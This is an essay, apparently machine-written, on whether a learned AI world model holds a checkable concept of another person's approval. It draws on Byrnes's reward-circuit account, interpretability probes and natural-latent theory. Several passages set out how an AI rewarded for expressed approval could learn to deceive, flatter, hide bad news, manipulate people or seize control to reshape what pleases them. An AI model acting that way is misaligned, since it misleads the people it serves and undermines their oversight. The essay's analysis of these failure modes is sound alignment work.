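# Whether a learned world model contains a crisp concept of another agent's approval to verify against

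## What is being checked, and against what

A world model is the part of an agent that learns from data to represent and predict the agent's surroundings, including other people. Humans use theirs to expect another stair in the dark, or to expect a colleague to be annoyed about a missed meeting. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would connect a world model to a hardwired reward circuit, which does not learn and issues reward when it receives certain signals. Reward is a number that makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again, or less likely if the number is negative. In these proposals, the AI would receive reward when people approve of it, or when they feel pleasure, in the hope that it would come to want those things for their own sake.

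The reward may attach to something that often accompanies approval, such as smiles, compliments or the word "great", instead of to approval itself. An AI that has come to want smiles differs from one that wants people to be pleased with it. To check for this, an auditor needs to find something inside the world model that corresponds to approval and compare it with whatever the reward is really following. Whether any such thing exists depends on what the AI learned. Having an English word for approval doesn't guarantee that the network has a distinct representation of it.

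Nobody has built an AI of the proposed kind, so the evidence has to come from the two nearest things: language models, which learn about people by predicting text, and human brains, which the proposal imitates.

### A world model without labels

The most detailed version of the idea comes from Steven Byrnes of the non-profit Astera Institute, who works on the safety of hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, mostly the cortex and striatum, starts out random and learns everything it contains within one lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows a plan in the genome and contains dozens of hardwired reward circuits, including those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*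 compares the Learning Subsystem to a neural network with random starting weights and describes the Steering Subsystem as setting what that network has to learn.

A fixed circuit has to react to some entries in the learned world model and ignore the rest, which is difficult because concepts that a system learns from scratch have no names. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184" as an example of a typical entry.

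Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) describes a listener who infers from a remark about politics that his acquaintance Rita thinks he is stupid, and feels hurt. To infer this, he needed a concept of Rita, some knowledge of politics, grammar and a sense of what people imply without saying it, all of which he learned during his life. Some pattern of firing in his cortex now represents this conclusion, and that pattern has to trigger a circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem that makes it unpleasant to be thought badly of. Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem. The world model is full of symbols, and nothing in the circuit indicates which of them means "Rita thinks I'm stupid".

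The genome can't wire the right neurons to the circuit, because it contains no information about Rita and the pattern did not exist when the genome did its work. Learning the connection would require correct answers, in the form of a signal that marks when somebody really is slighting the listener, and the original question was where that signal comes from.

Byrnes acknowledges another possibility: the puzzle has no solution, and brains therefore don't learn their social concepts from scratch. He doesn't believe this, but many evolutionary psychologists hold a similar view, and the question remains open for humans. An AI that starts from random weights does learn its concepts from scratch, so they are unlabelled whatever turns out to be true of people.

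### A crude detector that trains a learned one

Newly hatched geese show how a fixed circuit might locate a learned concept. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object nearby and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

Byrnes proposes the following mechanism. The gosling's brainstem contains a simple image processor that responds to anything roughly mother-like, evidently with a low threshold. A separate, small trainable predictor takes input from the learned visual system and sends its output to the reward circuit along a connection that the genome fixed in advance. During the critical hours, each time the image processor fires, it trains the predictor to give a high score to whatever is in view. This training stops permanently when the critical hours end. By then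 the predictor detects the particular look of the gosling's own mother and is far more discerning than the image processor that trained it. The reward circuit can then reward the gosling for staying close to whatever activates the predictor.

Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about algorithms and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature closely, so it is better treated as a demonstration that grounding is possible than as goose biology. This type of grounding doesn't give the circuit a concept of a mother. The circuit ends up picking out the mother because mothers are what goslings see at that age, and if a boot is there instead, it picks out the boot just as firmly. Another weakness of a frozen detector is that the representations it reads may shift as the animal keeps learning. This is one side of a dilemma about updating labels, which bears on what an auditor may certify.

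Byrnes thinks that an inborn smile detector, working like the mother detector, is probably not the main mechanism for approval in humans. In the discussion under the 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he points out that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which would be odd if those intuitions depended on seeing faces.

### Reading someone else's feelings with one's own

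His alternative starts from the agent's own feelings. When someone gets punched in the stomach, he cringes, and over the years a predictor in his brain learns which patterns in the world model go with cringing. One of them is "my stomach is getting punched." The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with it, so seeing another man get punched should produce a weak cringe signal too. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It need not lead to kindness, since a circuit could just as well use the signal to produce envy or schadenfreude.

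In that simple form the idea has two holes, and Byrnes notes both. The circuit must distinguish a faint cringe on another's behalf from a faint cringe at the agent's own prospects. And every time the agent watches a punch without being hurt, the predictor has made a mistake, so ordinary learning should gradually train the response away. The later essay tries to plug them with attention and timing. For pleasure, the sequence runs like this:

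1. The world model sorts the agent's own bodily sensations into emotion concepts. One of them corresponds to pleasure, though nothing marks it as such.
2. The world model also learns what goes with what. The agent tends to smile when it feels pleasure, so "smile" and "pleasure" become linked.
3. While the agent is attending to its own body, the hardwired circuit provides the correct answer, because it has direct access to whether the agent is feeling pleasure at that moment. A small predictor learns which concept in the world model matches.
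4. The agent notices another person, Zoe. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and the like fire, and attention swings away from the agent's own body. The predictor stops learning but keeps running. Its emotion concepts, now cut loose from the agent's own sensations, settle on whatever fits the scene. Zoe is smiling, so "pleasure" becomes weakly active.
5. The predictor responds with a weak pleasure signal. A gate that opens only at such moments lets the signal through, and the circuit treats it as news of Zoe's feelings.

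The gate solves the first problem by marking the signal as being about someone else, and it solves the second because the predictor learns nothing while the gate is open. Byrnes thinks "simulation" may be too strong a word for this, since the thought of Zoe only has to bring a feeling-concept with it.

The mechanism needs a single concept of pleasure that applies to both oneself and others. A commenter on the essay doubted that one concept would do for both, since thinking "she's happy" may well resemble thinking "I'm happy" without either thought resembling the experience of happiness. Byrnes answered that the overlap is like that between "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", and that people can learn which outward signs accompany a feeling in themselves, then use those signs to infer the feeling in someone else. This seems plausible, but neither of them offered a measurement.

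Another exchange in the same thread matters more to an auditor. The critic asked why the predictor wouldn't also pick up everything else that was active at the time. If a spider drops onto an old exercise bike in a dark basement, does the person become afraid of exercise bikes? Byrnes more or less accepted that they would. He thinks that after one such event the predictor treats exercise bikes as weak evidence of danger, along with that basement, that particular bike and that kind of lighting. Five spiders on five bikes in five different places would strengthen the link to bikes in general, and a run of uneventful bikes would weaken it again. If that is right, a hardwired signal attaches at first to several things that occurred together, and only varied experience narrows it down. An auditor would therefore often find the signal only partly attached to the right concept.

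Byrnes considers the inborn detectors and the trainable predictors solid, and he feels fairly good about the attention mechanism and the gate. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified, and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus or brainstem several of the parts would be.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Once a circuit has a signal for "this other person seems to be feeling pleasure", it can issue reward based on that signal. In Byrnes's model, a friend-or-enemy setting makes the reward positive for a friend's pleasure and negative for an enemy's. The size of the reward depends on how high the stakes of dealing with that person feel, so a boss's displeasure affects us more than a neighbour's. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the output of this single circuit into four streams.

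| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward responds to the apparent pleasure or displeasure of a friend. Approval Reward responds to the same thing when the friend is thinking about the agent. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) suggests leaving the two enemy streams out of an AI and keeping these two. He argues that Sympathy Reward alone would give a powerful AI reason to strap everybody to a table and drip heroin into them. In people, Approval Reward works against this by producing pride, respect for what others want and a wish to live by shared norms.

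Approval, on this account, combines a particular person, a positive feeling in that person, and the direction of that feeling towards the agent. In the 2024 essay's example, compassion amounts to wanting a man named Ahmed to feel pleasure, while the drive to be liked amounts to wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure when he thinks about the agent. Byrnes claims that the circuit computes only the person and the feeling. It needs no extra detector for whether the feeling is about the agent, because it fires hardest when somebody makes eye contact, or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about the agent. The central case in Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) is likewise two people who are each paying attention to the other.

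He uses this to explain why some people crave admiration more than they feel compassion. In his example, Phoebe barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. She therefore gets most of her rewards while someone is thinking about her, and she grows up wanting to be liked. Someone with the same circuit who reacted to every passer-by and avoided eye contact because it was overwhelming would lean towards compassion.

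A circuit like this can produce a desire for approval even though no part of it refers to a concept of approval. Byrnes says that inborn drives in general need not match any familiar concept, and that names like "Approval Reward" are labels for clusters of situations in which the circuit happens to fire. The concept comes in later, through learning. Byrnes uses "desire" to mean a learned concept that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward, and it seems good only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

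This makes the check harder to avoid, because if the "about me" part rests on a coincidence, the coincidence can fail. Zoe may look straight at the agent while smiling about a phone call from her sister, and the circuit will still fire. An AI would also encounter different coincidences from a human child. Byrnes notes that an AI that learned about people by watching YouTube could acquire Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in the videos is reacting to it. It would need live conversation to acquire Approval Reward.

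An auditor therefore has to check both the wiring and the desire. Checking the wiring means finding out whether the signal that reaches the circuit really follows another person's pleasure, which she can do if she can find a concept of someone else's pleasure. Checking the desire means finding out which of the concepts that were active when reward arrived now seem good to the AI, and for that she needs all of those concepts.

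### What the builders would have to supply

The 2026 *Notes* list three ingredients for putting drives like these into an AI. The AI must have concepts that correspond to human emotions, in a form that something outside the learned model can read. It must use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people. And those thoughts must trigger the rewards.

Byrnes can think of only one approach for the last two, which is to copy how it works in humans. Builders would use face and speech detectors to direct the AI's attention to people, then let it watch and talk with them. They would have one advantage over parents, since they could use a video classifier to choose whose approval the AI cares about.

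Whether a crisp concept exists matters in practice for the first ingredient, which Byrnes sees three ways to get. The AI could have human-like emotions of its own and ground its concepts in them, by the five steps above. Or it could watch many humans and form whatever concepts help it predict them, and the programmers could then find and label the ones for emotions. Or the programmers could write that part of the model by hand. He suspects that writing it by hand makes little sense, because listing the emotions is easy compared with working out how each one connects to sights, sounds and situations, which the AI has to learn. He leans towards finding and labelling. All three would benefit from a thorough working model of human emotions, which he says does not exist.

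Language models are a poor test of grounding through one's own feelings, because they have no body to sense and no inborn circuit like the one Byrnes describes. They are a fair test of the find-and-label route, because they too have learned to predict people from many recordings of them, and researchers can inspect what they have learned. Studies of human brains are more relevant to whether the same concept of pleasure applies to both self and other.

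### Tools for looking inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat a list of several thousand activations as a point $h$ in a space with as many dimensions. A representation is any pattern in the activations that carries information about something. A feature is a single unit of representation, such as one neuron, that a researcher proposes stands for one concept.

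A direction is a line through the space of activations. If $v$ is a unit vector along that line, the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the position of the activations $h$ along it. Much research rests on the guess that some of these positions track quantities a person would recognise, such as how positive a sentence's tone is.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a labelled property from activations. She might collect a thousand short stories in which one character approves of another and a thousand in which he doesn't, record the activations $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the first thousand and negative for the second. Then she tests the probe on new stories. Byrnes compares the pleasure predictor in his model to such a probe. The brain's predictor gets its labels from the agent's own body, whereas an auditor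 has to rely on human judgements about what the characters feel. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separate network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and almost all of the amounts $f_i$ are zero for any given input. Training penalises both inaccurate copies and sums with too many terms. The researcher then looks at which inputs switch on a given entry and tries to work out what it stands for, which leaves room for wishful naming.

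In activation steering, a researcher changes a model's activations while it runs and observes the effect on its output. She replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ to push it along a direction $v$, or with $h - (v \cdot h)v$ to remove its component in that direction. If increasing "approval" this way doesn't change how the model's characters behave, the direction is probably a by-product that the model doesn't use to determine their behavior.

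### What would count as a crisp concept

An auditor should hope to find a crisp representation of another agent's approval, meaning one that meets five conditions.

1. It is readable. Someone outside the model can recover from the activations whether the other person approves, including in cases that played no part in building the reading tool.
2. It is unified. One representation covers the different forms that approval takes, so that a nod, a warm letter and a quiet feeling of respect all register in the same place.
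3. It is selective. It responds to approval and stays quiet for the things that keep approval company, such as politeness, agreement, good news or a person's general good mood.
4. It is stable across contexts. It keeps its meaning when the language, the topic or the people change, and when the model goes on learning.
5. The model uses it. Changing the representation changes what the model predicts or does about that person, in the way that a real change in approval should.

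A representation can meet most of these conditions and still be useless for verification. For example, an auditor might find a direction that tracks how cheerful the people in a scene are. It could be readable, unified, stable and heavily used, and fail only on selectivity. A reward fixed to it would amount to Sympathy Reward and lead to the same outcome, with people on heroin drips. The compound nature of approval probably causes the most difficulty for selectivity, since a candidate has to distinguish Zoe's pleasure from Ahmed's, and pleasure at the agent from pleasure at the weather. All five conditions come in degrees. How much of each is enough depends on how hard a capable AI will exploit any gap between the representation and approval, and on which sense of approval the auditor has in mind, since a warm feeling and a click on a rating button are very different targets.

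The search could end in one of three ways. The auditor may find a single feature that meets the conditions, which she can then compare with the reward. She may find a structured family of separate representations for the person, the feeling and its target, which the model combines in some regular way. Byrnes's analysis gives reason to expect this. She could work with such a family, but she would have to check how the parts combine as well as the parts themselves, because a model can represent Zoe, pleasure and the agent all at once without representing that Zoe is pleased with the agent. Or she may find nothing stable, only a collection of cues that a probe can combine to detect approval in one set of examples but not in the next. The AI might still predict people very well in that case, but the auditor would have nothing to compare with the reward.

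## Choosing which sense of approval or pleasure to test

Before an auditor can label examples to train an approval probe, she has to decide what counts as approval, since the English word can mean a warm feeling, a compliment, a verdict or a signature on a form. If she sorts stories by whether one character praises another, the probe will learn to detect praise, but if she sorts them by whether one character privately warms to another, it will learn something else, perhaps from the same activations. Both probes could score well, and she could call either of them an approval detector.

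Suppose Ana asks an AI for a report on a new product her team has spent a year on, and the report finds that hardly anybody wants to buy it. Ana is annoyed but says "great work." She judges the report correct, and a week later she is glad of it. When the software asks for a rating, she gives it three out of five. Whether she approved depends on which of these reactions counts as approval.

| Sense of approval | What it is | Ana | What a reward tied to it would encourage |
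|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | A positive feeling towards someone or something they did | Annoyed | Pleasant reading, with bad news softened or left out |
| Expressed | Outward signs such as praise, thanks or a smile, sincere or not | "Great work" | Whatever draws compliments, including from people who are only being polite |
| Judged | A verdict that the act met the standard that applies to it | Correct | Work that passes Ana's checks, including errors she can't catch |
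| Considered | The verdict she would reach with full information and time to reflect | Probably positive, since she is glad a week later | Reports that would hold up, if anyone could measure this |
| Recorded | A rating, click or score in a system | Three out of five | High scores by any route, including tampering with the form |

Byrnes's Approval Reward responds to felt approval, but even felt approval is ambiguous here. Ana is annoyed at the finding and may have no bad feeling about the AI that delivered it. Byrnes's circuit responds to a feeling regardless of what it is about, so it would probably respond to her annoyance as if she disapproved of the AI, and the AI would learn to keep bad news from her.

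Considered approval looks like the best target, but it is hypothetical, because nobody ever has full information. Ana's gladness a week later is another feeling, which we take as a hint of what her considered verdict would be. An AI that aimed at that later feeling could produce it by manipulating Ana. Byrnes argues that a single-minded AI that aimed to please people with its answers right away would give convincing answers instead of correct ones. One that aimed to please them in the long run would be worse, since it would have a reason to take control and change what pleases them.

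People sometimes care about approval that nobody is in a position to give. Byrnes points out that someone can be moved by how a cartoon character would see him, and there is nothing to gain from brainwashing a cartoon character. He suspects that most people get small doses of reward thousands of times a day by imagining how they look to people they admire. In his account, though, the motivating power of imagined approval grows out of real approval from real people.

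Builders would still have to design a reward that targets the hypothetical verdict. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make a complicated description, such as what people would want if they knew more, the goal of a brain-like AI. He thinks he could manage it for simple concepts, concrete things, things with an immediate right answer to check against, and things related to people's feelings. Recorded approval qualifies easily and felt approval might. Considered approval doesn't seem to, though it is the kind we would most like a powerful AI to pursue.

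### Why ordinary data run the senses together

The five senses of approval or pleasure usually agree. People who like a report tend to praise it, believe it and rate it highly. When the senses disagree, the evidence tends to be missing.

Byrnes imagines an AI whose builders have made it care about the approval of one man, Hugh. The AI may not have been honest on every occasion when Hugh approved of what it did, but Hugh expressed his approval on every occasion, presumably because approval he kept to himself would never have reached the AI.

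For example, suppose that on 1,000 occasions Hugh expresses approval and the AI gets reward. He feels approval on 900 of them, and the AI has been honest on 700. On another 1,000 occasions he says nothing and the AI gets no reward, though he silently approves on 200 and the AI has been honest on 500. Hugh's expressions then predict the reward correctly every time, his feelings 85% of the time, and the AI's honesty 60% of the time. A learning rule that favours the best predictor of reward will pick his expressions, even if the builders wanted it to track his feelings.

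Byrnes expects an AI trained like this to end up with something like an ordinary drive for status, and to be happy to lie and cheat for approval. He doubts that the builders could prevent this by freezing the AI's motives after it learns to win approval by good means but before it learns sneaky ones, because he thinks an AI would learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty. A system that learns by predicting what happens next has to keep track of how it comes across, since that affects what Hugh does in the next few seconds. Whether it told him the truth may not affect what he does until much later, if ever.

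This prediction is untested, and it looks weaker in settings where lies are discovered quickly. It concerns which concept the reward attaches to, not which concepts the world model contains. A capable world model would need a good concept of honesty just to predict liars, so an auditor might find that the concept is accurate even though the reward is attached to something else.

To separate the senses, she needs many cases like Ana's and a source of labels other than outward signs. Fiction is a good source of both, because a narrator can tell us that a girl hated her present and thanked her aunt warmly for it. Language models are trained on a huge amount of fiction, and some experiments on them measure praise and agreement separately. But video would mostly show the thanks, so if a language model separates felt from expressed approval, that is only modest evidence that an AI trained on video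 would too.

The other route Byrnes describes is to ground concepts in the AI's own feelings. This has an advantage here because the AI could learn from its own case that smiling and feeling pleasure don't always occur together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) suggests that very young children may not yet separate a feeling from its expression, as adults do. It repeats Darwin's story of a child of nearly four who, when asked what being in good spirits meant, answered "laughing, talking, and kissing". If an AI's concepts develop in a similar order, an auditor who looks early could find one representation for both the feeling and its expression. If a reward is attached to that early representation, it could end up attached to either one when the representation splits.

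### Whether pleasure is one thing

If the auditor chooses felt approval, she needs to find someone else's pleasure in the world model. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether pleasure is a single thing.

The simplest view is that all pleasures share a feeling. On this view, sweets and philosophy cause the same feeling in different ways. The best argument for this is that pleasantness seems to be part of the experience itself. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2011) describes walking down a street and smelling jasmine from a garden. The smell seems pleasant before the walker has had any chance to form an attitude towards it.

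But pleasures don't seem to feel alike. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, bracing pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and finds no resemblance. If we add the satisfaction of finishing a crossword and the elation of an ovation, it is hard to say what feeling they could all share. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. Henry Sidgwick could find no common quality in his own pleasures, so in *Methods of Ethics* he defined pleasure by how we value it, as feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable when "considered merely as feeling", apart from its causes and consequences.

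Bramble replies that the pleasant feeling is spread throughout an experience, in amounts too small to notice individually. If one person enjoys a piece by Bach and another doesn't, the feeling runs through the first person's experience of the music and isn't a separate item alongside it. Sunbathing and drinking beer each involve many of these tiny feelings, but in different patterns, so we miss the likeness. He adds that people are surprisingly bad at knowing what they feel. He borrows an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. Schwitzgebel looks inward and sincerely but wrongly concludes that he isn't angry.

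This answer protects the theory by making the shared feeling nearly undetectable, which leaves little direct evidence for it. But it also weakens the objection, because if introspection misses anger at the sink, its failure to find a feeling common to all pleasures is only weak evidence against one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another reason to be cautious about introspection. Demanding mental tasks seem to reduce the brain activity that may represent how we feel, and introspection may be one of those tasks.

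J. N. Findlay had a different objection. If pleasure were just a quality of experience, like loudness, it would be a fluke that everybody seeks it. Bramble answers, following Irwin Goldstein, that we seek pleasure because we recognise that it is good. It is less clear that a puppy recognises anything as good, and Bramble raises this worry about animals.

### Pleasure as an attitude

The main alternative is that pleasures have in common our attitude towards them, rather than a feeling. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives the most exact version, on which a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring. By "wants" he means a sort of mental thumbs-up, which we can give to things we already have.

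The qualifications deal with counterexamples. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want the sting because it means the alcohol is working. The sting isn't a pleasure, because she doesn't want it for its own sake. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a child may long to taste it again, and then find it disgustingly sweet. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he doesn't want this particular taste once he has it.

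If this is right, the heterogeneity problem goes away. Sunbathing and drinking beer needn't feel alike, since all they share is that the person wants the experience while having it. The theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, because wanting something to be so is the opposite of wanting it not to be so. It is much harder to say what would make one bare feeling the opposite of another.

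Bramble's best argument against attitude theories concerns experiences that people don't notice. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, a refrigerator whines for so long that its owner stops hearing it. When the noise stops, he notices a headache and realises how unpleasant the noise had been. Bramble says the owner can hardly have wanted the experience to stop if he had no idea he was having it. Heathwood's theory allows for people who don't know that they want a sensation, but not for pleasant sensations they are unaware of. Heathwood and Feldman have since given quite different answers, and Bramble (2020) concludes in *Unknown pleasures* that neither works.

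Another question is whether someone can want a sensation for its own sake and still find it unpleasant. Feldman describes a researcher who makes himself dizzy in order to study dizziness, and eventually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Heathwood argues that if the researcher really favours the sensation for itself, he is attracted to it, so he likes it and therefore finds it pleasant. He thinks we resist this conclusion only because we dislike dizziness ourselves, much as his mother can't stand the vindaloo he loves.

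This is a good reply to the dizziness case, but it works partly because a mental thumbs-up sounds a lot like liking. If it means liking, the theory explains pleasure by something very close to pleasure. If it means only wanting, addiction is a problem. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to cravings that persist for years and bring no pleasure when the addict gives in to them. It argues that any restriction on desire strong enough to exclude such cases would have to mention pleasure again.

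Feldman's own theory makes pleasure an attitude towards a state of affairs, more like belief than like a sensation. Heathwood, for example, observes that he can be pleased that the Red Sox won the championship without feeling any pleasant sensation. The theory fits approval well, since approval is always of something, but it fits naps and good moods badly because they needn't be about anything. It also seems to require babies to have attitudes towards propositions. Unlike belief, pleasure can also shift from one object to another. The Stanford entry describes experiments in which people came to like a drink better after seeing a smiling face without being aware of it. The entry suggests that pleasure may instead be a general openness or welcome, which can exist without an object and then attach to one, sometimes the wrong one.

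### What each view gives an auditor to look for

None of this settles what a world model contains, because philosophers are asking what pleasure is and the auditor is asking how a model represents it. People used one word, "jade", for two different minerals, and a model could likewise have one concept for several things. All the theories agree about ordinary cases such as massages and headaches, so a model could predict people well in those cases without its concept matching any one theory better than the others. It is therefore more informative to test unusual cases, where the theories disagree.

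If pleasures share a feeling, she should look for a single feature that becomes active when a character sunbathes, drinks a cold beer or solves a puzzle, and that is separate from the representation of what he is enjoying. A probe trained on sunbathing should then work on puzzles. The feature should respond a little to pleasures the character hasn't noticed, and whatever represents displeasure should respond to the man at the sink.

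If pleasure is a kind of wanting, the auditor can't test for it with a list of pleasant things. Two people can eat the same vindaloo and only one of them enjoy it, so the representation has to track the eater's enjoyment rather than the dish. It should not activate for the woman who wants the sting of the alcohol. The addict is an especially important case, because if the representation responds as strongly to his joyless craving as to someone's enjoyment, a reward based on it would encourage an AI to feed cravings or create them.

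*Pleasure and Desire* offers a newer proposal, that pleasure is a representation of adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the organism. On this view, pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that sugar or fat has arrived. The auditor would then want the model's estimate of the value represented inside another person, which could be positive even if that person sincerely denied enjoying anything.

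Feldman's view requires a representation of both who is pleased and what they are pleased about. Ana can be annoyed that the product will fail and pleased that the AI told her, and a single variable for her mood can't represent both. The auditor could write a second version of the story, in which Ana is delighted by the finding and irritated with the AI, and check whether the activations distinguish the two versions.

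If pleasure can occur without being about anything in particular, she also has to check how the model links pleasure to its object. Suppose Ana reads the same report just after hearing that her daughter has passed an exam. She will probably judge it more kindly, and an accurate world model should predict that. But the model needs to keep "Ana is in a good mood" separate from "Ana is pleased with the report". If the reward is based on the first, the AI will learn to deliver its reports on days when Ana has had good news.

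## What natural-abstraction arguments lead one to expect

Before searching a world model for a concept of felt approval, an auditor would want to know how likely the AI is to have formed one. If any capable learner in our world ends up with roughly the same concepts, the model should contain approval, and she has to locate it. But approval may be a concept that only humans have if concepts depend mostly on the learner.

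The natural abstraction hypothesis favours the first possibility. An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps with prediction. Under this hypothesis, some abstractions are natural, meaning a wide variety of minds will converge on them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed it and has spent years trying to turn it into mathematics.

### Why different minds might form the same concepts

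Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts with the question of why many trained neural networks, with various designs and training data, have a single neuron or simple direction that responds to trees. Predictive power can't be the explanation, since a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest better than these networks do, yet nothing in it would stand for a tree. Every fact about the trees would be somewhere in the simulation, but somebody would still have to work out which molecules to group together.

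He thinks the explanation is distance. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk affects the air beside it, but noise soon hides the effect. From the far side of a field, only the tree's presence and rough size still matter. A learner with limited capacity can't store all the molecular detail, so it does best to keep the summary. The noise comes from the world and not from the learner, so different learners should keep about the same summary.

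Language provides some everyday support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to single out one meaning among all possible ones, so babies must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they heard the word.

Approval looks like a good candidate too. When Ana reads the AI's report, her reaction involves an enormous number of neurons, but hardly any of that detail reaches a colleague across the room. He learns something more like "she's pleased with it" from her face, her words and what she does next. But the argument only covers information that reaches other people. If Ana hides a feeling perfectly and never acts on it, it is as inaccessible to everyone else as the position of a molecule in the trunk.

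### Natural latents

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed data. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, who would give the same odds on anything they can both observe. Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big neural network. Alice wants to know whether her concept, the die's bias, is anywhere in Bob's network.

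Call the observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the latent $\Lambda$. It is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_{-i}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Here $X_{-i}$ means all the observations except $X_i$, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). Mediation means that, once we know $\Lambda$, one observation gives no further information about the others. Redundancy means that we can recover $\Lambda$, to within a small error $\varepsilon$, with any one observation missing. The bias of a die meets both conditions over a thousand rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias and any 999 of them give about the same estimate of it.

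Wentworth and Lorell state their theorem with a stricter redundancy condition, which requires that each observation alone be enough to recover the latent. With only two observations, the two conditions are the same, because leaving one out leaves just the other. A long series can also meet the stricter condition if we group its observations, for example into the first 500 rolls and the last 500.

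The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the relevant part of the world into the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They assign the same probabilities to them.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything that connects $X_1$ with $X_2$.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

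The proof is short. Anything that we can recover from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone is information that the two share. By mediation, all the shared information goes through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain Alice's. In the other direction, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, or $X_2$ itself, since either one satisfies mediation trivially. Alice is therefore safe against every choice he might make only if each observation determines her latent. The result survives approximation:

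$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the error in Bob's mediation and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ the error in Alice's redundancy.

If Alice is the auditor and Bob is the AI, this is the kind of guarantee she wants. If her concept of approval is natural over some observations that she and the AI predict equally well, then the AI's latent for those observations determines whether the person approves, even though nobody taught the AI the word "approval".

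But the proof also shows that we can conclude little from this about the form of the AI's concept. Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent, so he could simply store the raw recording. Someone could work out approval from the recording, but nothing in Bob's model would represent it. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect a system to store the natural latent itself. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are connected, so a system short of capacity should tend to store it. It is also the most that one can recover from each observation separately, which makes it useful to a system that has to cope with missing inputs. Both reasons seem plausible for real networks, but neither is part of the theorem.

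### Five cues and one approval

Suppose Ana is equally likely to approve or not approve of a piece of work. Five cues depend on her approval: her smile, her tone, her thanks, her posture and whether she asks a friendly question. Each correctly indicates whether she approves with probability 0.9, and once we know whether she approves, the cues are independent of one another.

Mediation holds because we assumed it. Redundancy nearly holds, because any four cues reduce the uncertainty about Ana's approval from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 5% of cases where the four cues split two against two. Approval is therefore close to a natural latent over these cues, and adding cues brings it closer. With twenty cues in two groups of ten, each group alone leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains the connection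 between the groups then determines Ana's approval to within about 0.005 bits.

This gives a variable for whether Ana approves at this moment. An auditor also wants the general concept of approval, which covers Zoe and Ahmed as well. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar distinction with dogs. The general concept of a dog is a natural latent between individual dogs, and contains information relevant to many dogs but not the details of any one. For approval, the equivalent would be whatever we can learn about other people's approval from one person's, such as what tends to cause it and what tends to follow.

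### What politeness does to the numbers

Now suppose that 20% of people always display approval out of politeness, and everyone else displays what they feel. The five cues work as before, except that they match what people display.

Out of 100 people, 50 approve, and all 50 display approval. Of the 50 who disapprove, ten display approval out of politeness. So of the 60 people who display approval, ten, or one in six, disapprove. An observer who counts more cues becomes surer that he is looking at a display of approval, but the chance that someone displaying approval actually disapproves is still one in six.

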